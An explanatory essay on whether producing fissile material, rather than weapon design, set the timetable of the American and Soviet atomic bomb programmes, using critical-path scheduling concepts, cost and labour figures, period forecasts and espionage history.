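# Fissile material as the pacing item in nuclear weapons programmes, and the comparison with compute in AI

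## What must a state make before it can build a bomb, and what would it mean for that to set the pace?

Nuclear weapons draw their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. The few materials that can sustain fission fast enough for an explosion are called fissile materials, and in practice bombs use highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium. Neither occurs in nature in usable form, so a state that wants a bomb must make one of them or get it from someone who has made it. Ten states have built nuclear weapons since 1945. Nine still hold them, and the tenth, South Africa, made six in the 1980s and then dismantled them, as Feiveson, Glaser and colleagues recount in an essay drawn from their book *Unmaking the Bomb*.

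Many arms control specialists believe that the timetable of a bomb programme depends on making fissile material, rather than on learning how to design a weapon. Mian and von Hippel (2015), in *Policy and Technical Issues Facing a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty*, write that producing enough of it has been the "largest obstacle" ever since the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Carnegie Endowment's *Going Nuclear* (2001) calls it the "major technical barrier" and says that most states could draw up a blueprint. *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009, updated 2024), by the American advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, calls a lack of material the "main constraining factor". Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied the idea to compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems.

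The words "obstacle" and "barrier" describe difficulty, but a difficult task is not necessarily the one that holds up a project. It can use most of the budget and still finish early. Testing the claim about timetables requires a plain account of what a state has to make, then some terms from project planning.

### Why a bomb needs fissile material

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, it releases energy and one or more new neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If each fission causes on average more than one other, the reaction grows exponentially. The National Academies' *Physics and Technology of Nuclear-Explosive Materials* defines weapon material as material that can support a growing chain reaction in the right quantity, purity and shape. According to Feiveson and colleagues, fission releases tens of millions of times as much energy as the same weight of chemical explosives.

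Natural uranium cannot be used directly in a bomb because only about 0.7% of it is U-235. Nearly all the rest is U-238, a slightly heavier form (isotope) of uranium that splits only when hit by energetic neutrons and cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Plutonium can sustain one, but only traces of it occur in nature.

### The two routes

A state taking the uranium route mines ore, concentrates it into a powder called yellowcake and converts the powder into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, according to the Arms Control Association's account of Iran's options. It then enriches the uranium, which means raising the share of U-235. Uranium usually counts as highly enriched (HEU) at 20% U-235, and weapon programmes generally go to 90% or more. Enrichment is the hard part because U-235 and U-238 behave almost identically, both chemically and physically, so a plant has to exploit a tiny difference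 in mass over and over again. Several technologies can do this, and plant sizes have changed a great deal since the 1940s.

The plutonium route also starts with mined uranium but can skip enrichment. The state loads uranium into a production reactor, where some of the U-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then extracts the plutonium from the used fuel. The Union of Concerned Scientists rates this separation as easier than enrichment, since plutonium and uranium are different elements and chemical methods can separate them. But the used fuel is dangerously radioactive, so workers have to process it by remote control behind heavy shielding. A state that chooses plutonium therefore needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant instead of one very demanding enrichment plant, and has to wait while the reactor runs.

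The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study for the US Congress, divides bomb-making into three stages: producing the fissile material, turning it into a weapon, and fitting the weapon to an aircraft or missile. It ranks producing the material as the most difficult stage and estimates that dedicated plants for it would probably cost many times as much as designing and making all the other components. Even a minimal programme to make one or two bombs, with little secrecy or with foreign help, would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Iraq spent more than twenty times that minimum before 1991.

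Weapon work here means all the steps between obtaining the material and having a working device, including design, testing of parts, manufacture and assembly. Much of it needs no fissile material. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that a state can pay for and complete the non-nuclear development well before its plants deliver fissile material, and gives Iraq as the example. According to the Carnegie Endowment, however, Iraq's work on the non-nuclear components met considerable setbacks and had still not succeeded by the Gulf War, after several years of effort. Iraq had not made enough fissile material for a bomb by then either, so the case shows that weapon work can start early, but not whether the weapon work or the material would have been finished last.

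### How much is enough?

The amount of material in a bomb varies with the design, the enrichment and the intended yield. The IAEA, the international agency that checks that civil nuclear material stays in civil use, uses fixed figures called significant quantities, which are 25 kg of U-235 contained in HEU and 8 kg of plutonium. It defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount for which one cannot exclude the possibility of making an explosive device. The figure allows for losses in processing, and the agency cautions against confusing it with a critical mass, the least that will sustain a chain reaction.

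Inspectors aim to visit often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between two visits. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, and that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it did the same. He also objects to treating the significant quantity as the minimum for a bomb, as the Carnegie Endowment does. The Nagasaki bomb supports his objection, since it held about 6 kg of plutonium, less than the IAEA's figure. Where no record gives the real amount, the IAEA's figures are a rough marker of when a state had enough for a first device.

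### Pacing item, critical path and slack

In the late 1950s James Kelley, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand, and Morgan Walker, an engineer at the chemical company du Pont, developed a way to schedule large construction projects by computer. They drew a project as a network of jobs, each with a duration, in which some jobs have to wait for others. The chain of jobs that takes longest from start to finish is called the critical path, and its length is the shortest time the project can take.

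*Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) calls a job critical if the time available for it equals the time it takes, and notes that delaying such a job delays the whole project by a comparable amount. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, specifies that in a schedule with no fixed dates, the finish slips day for day with the critical job. Such a job is a pacing item. Other jobs have slack, the amount of time they can slip without delaying the finish. Waiting for a delivery also counts as a job, which matters for states that ordered a reactor or fuel from abroad.

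In a hypothetical programme, a state needs five years to produce enough material for one bomb and three years for the weapon work. Both start on the same day and run in parallel, and final assembly takes negligible time. The bomb is ready after five years, the longer of the two periods. Material is the pacing item, and weapon work has two years of slack.

| Change to the plan | Material ready | Weapon work done | Bomb ready | Pacing item |
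|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 5 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Material |
| Plant runs one year late | Year 6 | Year 3 | Year 6 | Material |
| Weapon work runs one year late | Year 5 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Material |
| Weapon work runs three years late | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 6 | Weapon work |
| Plant delivers in two years | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 3 | Weapon work |

In the last row the state gets its material three years sooner but its bomb only two years sooner, because weapon work has become the longer job. Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989), in *The origins of CPM*, describe the same effect in construction, where other jobs become critical as planners shorten one critical job. So although fissile material set the pace in the 1940s, it might not in later programmes if enrichment became quick and weapon work did not.

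Durations also depend on money. Kelley and Walker gave every job a "normal" duration, at which it costs least, and a shorter "crash" duration, at which it costs more. The five years in the example reflect what this state chose to spend. A richer or more frightened government might build two kinds of plant at once and wait three and a half years.

### Why arriving last proves little

A historian might find that the last part of the weapon was finished in the same month as the material arrived. This could easily happen in the invented programme, where the designers have three years of work and know that no material will come before year five. Their superiors have every reason to hire fewer people, or to let them try a lighter design, so that the work takes all five years. The historian would see the same dates if the weapon work had needed five years at full speed, in which case a faster plant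 would have gained the state nothing.

Construction lawyers know this problem and, confusingly, call it "pacing", meaning that a contractor slows its own work to match someone else's delay. Underwood (2022) asks why a contractor should "hurry up and wait", and adds that work slowed on purpose can look on paper like a second, independent delay. In an example from Martin and Banta, a contractor took 89 days to replace a bent, a supporting frame, after finishing earlier ones in 45. It explained that the new beams were three months away and that it saw no reason to rush. The explanation is believable because the earlier 45-day replacements show how fast the crew worked when nothing held it back.

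A first bomb has no predecessor to compare it with. According to the abstract of a 2024 conference paper from AACE International, a professional body for cost engineers, pacing is a conscious decision, and analysis of the schedule alone cannot prove it. One also needs records from the time. Pacing could work in the other direction too, because a government that expected trouble with its design might let its plants take longer.

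### What to look for in each programme

For a real programme the final stretch does matter, since nobody can make the core of a weapon before the material exists. Let *M* be the time until a state has enough material for one device, *W* the time for the weapon work that needs no fissile material, and *F* the time for finishing the device and preparing the test. Then

- time to first test = max(*M*, *W*) + *F*
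- material-to-test gap = *F* + max(0, *W* − *M*)

The gap shrinks to *F* if the weapon work was done in time, and grows by the full delay if it was late.

IAEA estimates help to judge how small *F* can be. Assuming that all the facilities exist, that staff have rehearsed the processes, and that the non-nuclear parts are already made and tested, the IAEA allows seven to ten days to turn plutonium or HEU metal into finished components, one to three weeks from oxides and other compounds, and one to three months from used reactor fuel. These times exclude transport, assembly and everything later. A first programme would be slower. Still, a gap of a few months is consistent with weapon work that was ready, while a gap of several years suggests it was not, unless the government delayed the test.

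Some observations would support the claim that material set the pace:

- Designers had finished and were waiting. They had tested the non-nuclear parts, or had moved to other work, before the plant delivered. This is the best evidence, because it shows slack directly.
- The material-to-test gap was short. On its own this is weak, since designers who timed their work to the delivery would produce a short gap too.
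- The expected date of the test slipped along with the plant. If a reactor started a year late and the test moved by about a year, that is the day-for-day relation which defines a pacing item. It takes forecasts written before the delay to show it.

Others would count against it:

- Enough material for a bomb lay unused while the weapon work went on.
- A design failed, or a component did, and the state had to start that part again with material already in store.
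- The plant ran late and the test date did not move.

Unused material counts only if the state was trying to build a bomb at the time. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that every country with a reactor or an enrichment plant has some capability to make weapon-usable material, and most of them have no weapons programme. The Office of Technology Assessment called the main long-term barriers institutional rather than technological, since much depends on whether a government thinks a bomb would serve its interests. Political choices can also obscure when a state first had a bomb. A government may have a finished device but postpone the test for diplomatic reasons. It may also never test, because a simple fission weapon does not strictly require a nuclear test, and the date of its first bomb is then an estimate.

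## Did fissile material set the pace of the Manhattan Project?

The United States wanted a bomb as early as possible, so political hesitation did not affect the dates of its programme. President Franklin Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on 28 December 1942. Gosling (2010) writes in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Department of Energy, that General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, made all his decisions with the aim of having a bomb in time to use in the war. Groves also made forecasts in 1944 and 1945, which can be compared with what happened.

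The project had three main sites. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington state made plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico developed the weapons. Builders broke ground for the first big enrichment plant in February 1943, and scientists began arriving at Los Alamos in March. The decision about the plants had to come first because, as *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021) puts it, without some confidence in the material there would have been little purpose in developing a weapon.

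### Money and labour

By the end of 1945 the project had cost about $1.9 billion, or $21.6 billion in 1996 prices. The breakdown below comes from the historians Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, via the Brookings Institution. Wellerstein (2013) calculated the percentages in *The price of the Manhattan Project*.

| Site or item | Purpose | Cost to end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | HEU, plus a small experimental reactor | $1,188 million | 63% |
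| Hanford | Plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Special operating materials | Mostly uranium, also graphite and fluorine | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos | Weapon work | $74 million | 4% |
| Research and development | General | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | Administration | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | Back-up for the Hanford reactors | $27 million | 1% |

Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, concludes that about 80% of the project's money went to the plants for producing fissile material, though he notes that popular accounts focus mostly on Los Alamos.

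Labour followed the same pattern. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) cites a formerly secret personnel report that gives peak employment as 125,310, in June 1944. Turnover was high, with about a fifth of Hanford's construction workers leaving each month, so the project hired some 610,000 people by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of them joined before the war ended, assuming a constant turnover of 17% a month.

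In April 1945, Groves told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that Oak Ridge had 32,000 construction workers and 47,000 operators, Hanford had about 6,500 operators, and Los Alamos employed about 6,100 people (Groves, 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). Los Alamos thus had roughly 7% of the workers at the three sites, and its share would have been smaller a year earlier, when Hanford still had many construction workers.

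These figures show that producing fissile material was by far the largest job, but not necessarily the slowest. Los Alamos, with 4% of the budget, could still have delayed the rest of the project, and hiring more construction workers would not have sped up its work.

The timing of the spending is another reason not to infer how long each part of the project took from how much it cost. Monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944 and had dropped to $47 million by July 1945, the month of the first nuclear test, according to figures from Hewlett and Anderson that Groves's biographer Stan Norris posted in a comment on Wellerstein's article. Most of the money went to construction, which was largely finished before the project had either a working plutonium bomb design or enough HEU for a bomb.

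The project also spent much of its money on capacity that did little for the first bombs. The gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge was the most expensive single item, at $512 million. Yet in April 1945 Groves reported that the project had so far relied on the electromagnetic plant to bring uranium to weapon grade, and was only beginning to combine the two plants.

### Several plants at once

Some of this apparent waste was deliberate. In May 1942 the scientists advising the government had four ways of making fissile material and could not tell which would work best, so they recommended pushing all four towards production. In November the project's leaders dropped one of them, the gas centrifuge. They took the other three straight to full scale, without the pilot plants that an ordinary manufacturer would have built first. Groves told Stimson that the planners had expected at least one method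 to run into insurmountable difficulties.

Groves paid for what project planners call the crash duration, the shortest time in which extra spending can finish a project. He told the scientists in Chicago that time was more valuable than money, and that they should pursue more than one approach if no design stood out.

Building several kinds of plant seems to have saved time, because the experts had backed the wrong one. In late 1942, a review committee under Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer, put gaseous diffusion first. It recommended only a small electromagnetic plant because it believed the method could not produce enough U-235 to matter militarily. But engineers struggled into 1944 to make a key component of the gaseous diffusion plant, and in 1943 Groves had already cut that plant's role to supplying partly enriched uranium. The electromagnetic plant, which he had doubled in size, did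 the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb. In 1944 he added a thermal diffusion plant to supply more feed and gave the contractor ninety days to get it running. Had the project built only the committee's first choice, highly enriched uranium would almost certainly have arrived later.

Skipping the pilot plants also caused delays. Equipment in the first electromagnetic unit failed so badly that Groves shut it down in December 1943. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late, and even then produced much less than planned.

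### The uranium bomb

Los Alamos had less trouble with uranium. The gun-type design fired one piece of HEU into another, and an experimental result in December 1943 made the engineering easier than the designers had feared. Field tests of prototypes settled most of the remaining doubts in late 1944, and the laboratory froze the design in February 1945. It tested every component, according to Carr (2020), *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?*, but never set off a complete uranium bomb before the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

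The HEU took longer. Aircraft delivered the last pieces to Tinian, the Pacific island from which the bombers flew, on 26 July, according to the National Archives' *Little Boy*. That was five months after the design freeze. The project spent some of that time manufacturing parts and training aircrews, not just waiting for HEU.

Groves's plans for the second uranium bomb are better evidence. In April 1945 he expected the first around 1 August, the second before the end of the year, and later ones about every sixty days. The second bomb needed no new design, and Los Alamos already knew how to make its parts, so the supply of HEU is the obvious reason for a wait of up to five months. A participant's memoir, *Work on the Manhattan Project, Subsequent Events, and Little Known Facts* (2009), describes U-235 arriving in a "slow trickle", with enough for only one bomb by the time of Hiroshima.

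Accounts differ on why nobody tested this design. Gosling and Groves attribute this to confidence, while *The atomic bomb* (2026) attributes it to scarcity, since only about 64 kg of enriched uranium existed. Both could be true. On Groves's schedule, a test in August would have used up the only bomb and delayed the next one until near the end of the year.

Earlier forecasts also suggest that fissile material set the pace. In December 1942 James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, thought that the electromagnetic method might, if all went well, produce enough uranium for a bomb in 1944. The plant then started late and ran badly. The estimated amount required also doubled during 1942, and in July 1943 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, warned that a bomb would take three times as much material as earlier estimated. By August 1944 Groves was promising a uranium bomb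 for 1 August 1945. The expected date had moved back by most of a year, and the known causes were lower output than expected and a higher requirement.

So HEU was the pacing item for this bomb, given its gun-type design, which used the material inefficiently. Wellerstein recounts that after the plutonium test in July, Oppenheimer suggested recasting the HEU to make several implosion bombs. Groves refused because he wanted the finished weapon as soon as possible. If a more efficient design had been ready earlier, the same plants could have supplied enough HEU for a first uranium bomb sooner. The bomb's 64 kg of HEU also contained about twice the IAEA's significant quantity, which counts only the U-235. By that measure, the United States had enough for a bomb before it had enough for this one.

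### The plutonium bomb

Los Alamos began with a gun design for plutonium too, a 17-foot weapon called Thin Man. Two of the guns arrived in March 1944 and passed their field tests. Hanford had not yet started its first reactor, and plutonium did not arrive in quantity until May 1945. Based on those dates, the laboratory seemed to have more than a year of slack.

It lost that slack within four months. In April 1944 an experimental reactor at Oak Ridge sent Los Alamos its first sample of plutonium (*The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels*, 2021). Measurements confirmed the chemist Glenn Seaborg's warning that reactor-made plutonium would contain some plutonium-240, an isotope that emits stray neutrons. Those neutrons would start the reaction before the gun had brought the two pieces together, and the bomb would fizzle. On 17 July the project gave up the plutonium gun.

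The only remaining option was implosion, in which explosives compress the plutonium from all sides. Los Alamos had given it low priority, and in the summer of 1944 it seemed unlikely to work. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around it. Conant sent as many scientists as Chicago and Oak Ridge could spare and hired every civilian machinist he could find.

The crisis was a failure of weapon work, but its timing depended on the material, because nobody could measure how reactor-made plutonium behaved until a reactor had made some. Long before Hanford could supply enough for a bomb, part of the design work was waiting for the first few samples. The simple model of two jobs running side by side leaves out this dependence.

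Hanford's first reactor started in September 1944, but it lost power within hours and stopped because a by-product of fission was absorbing the neutrons the reaction needed. DuPont, the chemical company that built the plant, had installed many spare fuel channels over the objections of scientists who thought it too cautious. The operators used these channels to overcome the problem. Workers removed the first irradiated uranium on Christmas Day. Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium on 2 February 1945 and larger amounts from May.

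The laboratory approved an implosion design in March and planned a test for 4 July. Its chemists and metallurgists worked out how to process plutonium just before it began arriving in quantity in May. The test, called Trinity, took place on 16 July, four days after the core left for the site, so the gap between receiving enough plutonium and testing the bomb cannot have been much more than two months.

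A short gap is weak evidence by itself, but here the forecasts help.

| Date of forecast | Uranium bomb | Implosion bomb |
|---|---|---|
| August 1944 | By 1 August 1945 | April to June 1945, if experiments succeeded |
| April 1945 | About 1 August | Test in early July, use from late August |
| 24 July 1945 | Between 1 and 10 August | 6 August |
| Outcome | Used 6 August | Tested 16 July, used 9 August |

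The date for the uranium bomb hardly changed in a year, while the implosion date slipped. Groves told Stimson that he had hoped for an implosion bomb in late spring, but "scientific difficulties" had ended that hope. If the designers had been deliberately filling time, they would not have missed a date that Groves wanted them to meet.

Yet Groves described the effect of these difficulties partly in terms of material. The bomb would need more plutonium than planned and give less explosive force per pound, and he expected to have enough for a test in early July. The weaker design raised the amount Hanford had to deliver, so the weapon problem also lengthened the wait for material. The work at Hanford and Los Alamos was therefore harder to separate in practice than in the budget.

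Plutonium was so scarce in 1944 that a team at Los Alamos designed a huge steel vessel to contain the blast from the test's conventional explosives, so that they could recover the plutonium if the nuclear reaction failed. The organisers decided during final planning not to use the vessel. By April 1945 Groves expected to have an implosion bomb ready every ten days from late August. A planning paper of 24 July, held by the National Security Archive, forecast about three in September and possibly seven in December.

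By the spring of 1945, neither plutonium production nor bomb design had much slack. If Los Alamos had mastered implosion by New Year, the test could have come perhaps two months earlier at most, because there was no plutonium in quantity before May. If Hanford had delivered in quantity in February, the laboratory would have had the metal before it had an approved design or a reliable way to work it. The uranium bomb supports the claim that fissile material sets the pace, but the plutonium bomb supports it only in part, because a design failure in July 1944 used up more than a year of slack and recovering from it took the laboratory almost until the material arrived.

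## Why did the Soviet Union need four years when spies had supplied the design?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. Two of its spies, the physicist Klaus Fuchs and the machinist David Greenglass, had worked at Los Alamos during the war. In 1946 Yulii Khariton, the chief Soviet designer, wrote the specification for a bomb that resembled Fat Man, the American plutonium bomb, according to the Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested*. Soviet designers therefore started with a design that Los Alamos had reached only after a crisis and a year of emergency work. Even so, the Soviet project took 32 months to get from its first experimental reactor to its first test, compared with 31 months for the American project, which suggests that design was not the slow part of a bomb programme.

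### What the spies could and could not provide

Soviet physicists did not need spies to learn the theory. By 1940 Khariton and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich had worked out the conditions for a chain reaction (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025, *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*), and the Academy of Sciences had set up a uranium commission. Most of this work stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941. According to *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021), warnings from a Soviet physicist and reports from agents in the West then persuaded the government to take the military use of fission seriously. On 28 September 1942 the State Defence Committee ordered the Academy to resume uranium research and to report within about six months on whether a bomb was possible.

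Laboratory No. 2 opened in Moscow in April 1943 under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. In 1944 it had 100 people, including support staff, while the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 that June.

Intelligence may also have helped the scientists choose a route. According to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), Kurchatov decided as early as 1943 that making plutonium was the main task. After the 1949 test, Senator Edwin Johnson asked at a closed hearing how the Soviets could "stumble on to the very best way to do this job" without help. Burr (2009), who published an account of the hearing, notes that part of the answer came a few months later, when the British arrested Fuchs.

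Spies could not supply the uranium or the factories. Shamberg, an economist who had worked in the Soviet system, writes that the country had no uranium industry because it had never needed one. It had to find ore, purify it, build reactors and design a bomb at the same time. After Hiroshima, Stalin made the project the top national priority. He put Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge, and a new super-ministry took over any institute or factory it needed. The project used tens of thousands of workers and thousands of prisoners.

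The Soviet Union took nearly seven years to build a bomb, counting from the order of 1942, or four counting from Hiroshima. The project was tiny for about the first three years, so the second figure gives a better idea of how long the work took once the government made it a high priority.

### The search for uranium

Russian miners had been digging radioactive ore in Central Asia since 1908, but they wanted its radium for use in medicine and research and treated the uranium as waste. The main mine flooded and closed in 1936. Just before the German invasion, Mellor writes, the Soviet Union had no significant infrastructure for extracting uranium ore and no promising deposits. Its scientists had 1.5 tons of uranium at the end of 1940. The government would not pay for expensive mining until uranium had a practical use, and the scientists needed more uranium to find one.

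The State Defence Committee took over the search for uranium in 1943 and 1944. It reopened a mine and sent out prospectors, who found no new deposits. In late 1944 Beria persuaded the committee to give the mines to the secret police, who used prison labour. In April 1945 the Central Asian mines still had only 565 workers, including builders, and no roads. Donkeys and sometimes camels carried ore down from the Pamir mountains.

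In the spring of 1945 the secret police counted 430 tons of available ore. Soviet ore often contained as little as 1 or 2% uranium, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), so the 430 tons may have held 4 to 9 tons of the metal. Kurchatov wanted about 50 tons for his first experimental reactor, F-1.

The Americans and British were meanwhile trying to keep uranium ore out of Soviet hands through the Combined Development Trust, a joint body they had set up to buy supplies around the world. General Groves led the effort, which also had to secure uranium for his own plants, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). In December 1945 Groves wrote to the chairman of the Combined Policy Committee, which oversaw the Trust, that the Trust's member nations controlled 97% of the uranium output of the countries then producing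 it. He listed South Africa and Sweden, but not the Soviet Union, as having large low-grade deposits that could soon go into production.

The monopoly did not cover all the uranium in Germany. In May 1945 a Soviet team that included Khariton, the future bomb designer, went there to see what remained of the German nuclear project. It found some 100 tons of uranium compounds, part of which the Germans had taken from Belgium. The uranium reached the Soviet Union at the end of 1945 and went to a factory at Elektrostal, near Moscow, to be made into metal for F-1. Several German specialists also went to the Soviet Union. Nikolaus Riehl of the Auer company, which had made uranium metal for the German project, had left by June 1945 with six colleagues.

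Shamberg says that the German stock solved the problem of fuelling F-1, because there was not enough domestic uranium. The German stock could not have supplied the whole project. The first production reactor held about 120 to 130 tons of uranium (Diakov, 2011, *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*), more than the entire German stock, and F-1 had already used a large part of that stock.

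The rest came mostly from mines in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet zone of Germany. By July 1949 American analysts put Soviet production at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, of which 470 to 700 tons came from outside the country, including 250 to 400 tons from Saxony alone. These figures, from a US State Department note on that month's intelligence estimate, are guesses from abroad, not Soviet records. They are consistent with Mellor's account that a lack of uranium held up the bomb programme in the first few years after the war, until the mines in Eastern Europe relieved the shortage.

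### From the first reactor to the test

The F-1 reactor started in December 1946, within weeks of getting its fuel. Between June and November of that year, engineers had worked out how to make enough uranium metal. The lack of metal was evidently what held the reactor up, although a Moscow factory also had to learn to make very pure graphite, the material that slows the neutrons. The uranium itself had been in the country since the end of 1945, so much of the delay in 1946 came from turning it into usable metal, which more ore would not have sped up.

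The Soviet project, like the American one, pursued several routes to fissile material at once. In December 1945 the government set up one laboratory to develop reactors using heavy water instead of graphite, and two design bureaux for enrichment equipment. Kurchatov told Stalin in 1946 that they had chosen graphite because it was quicker, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. He seems to have been right, as the first Soviet heavy water reactor built for plutonium production started only in October 1951.

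Enrichment was late as well. Soviet engineers built four large gaseous diffusion plants between 1949 and 1963 and began replacing the diffusion equipment with centrifuges in 1964, according to Podvig's *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (2011). The first plant had trouble bringing uranium to weapon grade. This would have delayed the first test if the Soviet Union had relied on highly enriched uranium, but the 1949 bomb used plutonium.

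The first production reactor, known as reactor A, was in the Urals near Chelyabinsk. According to Diakov, it started on 10 June 1948 and reached its planned power 12 days later. The first fuel needed about 100 days in the reactor and another 30 to 40 days to cool, so reprocessing to separate the plutonium could not have begun before about November.

The reactor's tubes then corroded, fuel rods swelled and broke, and cooling water leaked into the graphite. At first the operators shut the reactor down for up to ten hours after each leak while the graphite dried. By January 1949 there were so many leaks that they stopped it altogether and replaced all the tubes, which took about three months. It restarted on 26 March.

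The effect of this shutdown on the date of the first bomb is uncertain. Reactor A had produced 16.5 kg of plutonium by the end of 1948, more than twice the 6 kg in the Nagasaki bomb. But the plutonium was still mixed with used fuel, some of it perhaps inside the stopped reactor, and could not be used in a bomb until the reprocessing plant had extracted it. The first plutonium metal appeared on 16 April 1949, ten months after the reactor started. Even if the leaks barely delayed the first bomb, they reduced the supply of plutonium for the next ones, since the reactor made only 19 kg in all of 1949.

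The Soviet test came four and a half months after the first plutonium metal was made. That first sample was not a full core, so the gap between having enough material for a core and testing it must have been shorter. At Trinity, that gap was no more than about two months.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First experimental reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 |
| First production reactor | September 1944 | June 1948 |
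| First plutonium from it | Reached Los Alamos in February 1945 | Metal in April 1949 |
| First test | July 1945 | August 1949 |
| First reactor to first test | 31 months | 32 months |

The Soviet Union started its first reactor four years after the United States did, and it was still four years behind at its first bomb test. It took three months less than the United States to get from the experimental reactor to the production reactor, but four months more to get from the production reactor to the test. Having the design did not close the gap, because the Soviet reactors and reprocessing plant took about as long to build and run as the American ones had.

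The comparison is limited because the Americans were working at top speed in wartime with undamaged industry, while the Soviet Union was recovering from a devastating invasion. A Soviet project without stolen information might have needed much longer than 31 months for the same steps. The totals could be similar because the Soviet Union was poorer but had an easier job.

### How much time did espionage save?

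Burr, citing David Holloway's history of the Soviet project, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), says that spying on the American programme saved the Soviets "a year or two". That seems a lot if fissile material was the pacing item, because a stolen design saves time only if developing the weapon would otherwise have taken longer than producing the material.

Making the material took from the autumn of 1945 to at least April 1949, about three and a half years. Los Alamos, with several thousand people, went from abandoning its plutonium gun to a successful test in one year. Without the spies' information, Soviet designers would probably have been slower, and they could not have discovered that reactor-made plutonium was unsuitable for a gun until they had a reactor to make some. The F-1 reactor could have given them samples in 1947, leaving about two years to develop implosion while the plutonium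 plants were under construction. Whether that would have been enough is a guess, since they had the American design.

The intelligence could have saved a year or two even if material set the pace, because it covered more than the design of a bomb. Anything the scientists learned about reactors and plutonium would have shortened the work of producing material. The most useful information may have been that a bomb worked, which Steury, a CIA historian, calls an "incalculable advantage". The Soviet Union did not need spies to know this after August 1945. Steury writes that information the Americans published after the war and the expertise of German scientists also helped. No one has separated the effect of the stolen design from that of these other sources.

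There is less evidence about the weapon work than about the plants. According to the Presidential Library, engineers had successfully tested the bomb's systems and mechanisms in drops before the nuclear explosion. This suggests that the non-nuclear parts were ready by the time the plutonium was, but it doesn't show how long they had been ready. According to a CIA memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the "highest Soviet authority" was seriously disturbed by a lack of progress in the summer of 1947. At that time F-1 had started but reactor A had not, and the project had no source that could produce enough plutonium for a bomb.

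### What the Americans expected

Few people in the West expected a Soviet bomb by 1949. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that Groves thought the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years, while the physicist Leo Szilard thought it might need six. President Harry Truman thought it would never build one, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), which summarises Michael Gordin's history *Red Cloud at Dawn*, gives other estimates.

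| Forecaster | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| Groves | 15 to 20 years after 1945 |
| Szilard | Perhaps six years after 1945 |
| CIA, October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| CIA, December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| CIA, July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| An engineer in *Look* magazine, 1948 | 1954 |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Mid to late 1950s |
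| British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 |
| Outcome | August 1949 |

The CIA's first forecast was its most accurate. As its analysts studied the matter further, they moved towards 1953, and they repeated that date on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. Burr found that they repeated it on 20 September, when American aircraft had already collected fallout from the test. The CIA's director told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months". That is roughly true of the earliest date it had considered possible, but the date it had considered most probable was off by nearly four years.

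The forecasters made different mistakes. In public, Groves based his long estimate on Soviet industry and engineers. He wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union lacked the "precision industry, technical skill or scientific numerical strength" to match the American achievement. This judgement covered both the fissile material and the weapon. According to Marginal Revolution, the engineers were not the cause of the delay, although the troubles of reactor A show that they did cause some.

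Soviet secrecy made it almost impossible to follow the project directly, so the CIA and the British concentrated on uranium ore, which seemed measurable. The analysts knew that the Soviet Union had no high-grade deposits, and Western governments had bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment. The analysts judged that this shortage cancelled out any advantage from spies or German scientists. But their figures for Soviet ore came from prewar surveys, and they had no direct evidence of the deposits that Soviet miners were working in the Urals by 1946.

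In 1947 the analysts got better evidence from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. The plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal, and a source supplied shipping papers for a delivery to Riehl's factory at Elektrostal. From the amount of calcium, the analysts calculated that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, enough to fill reactor A in about two months.

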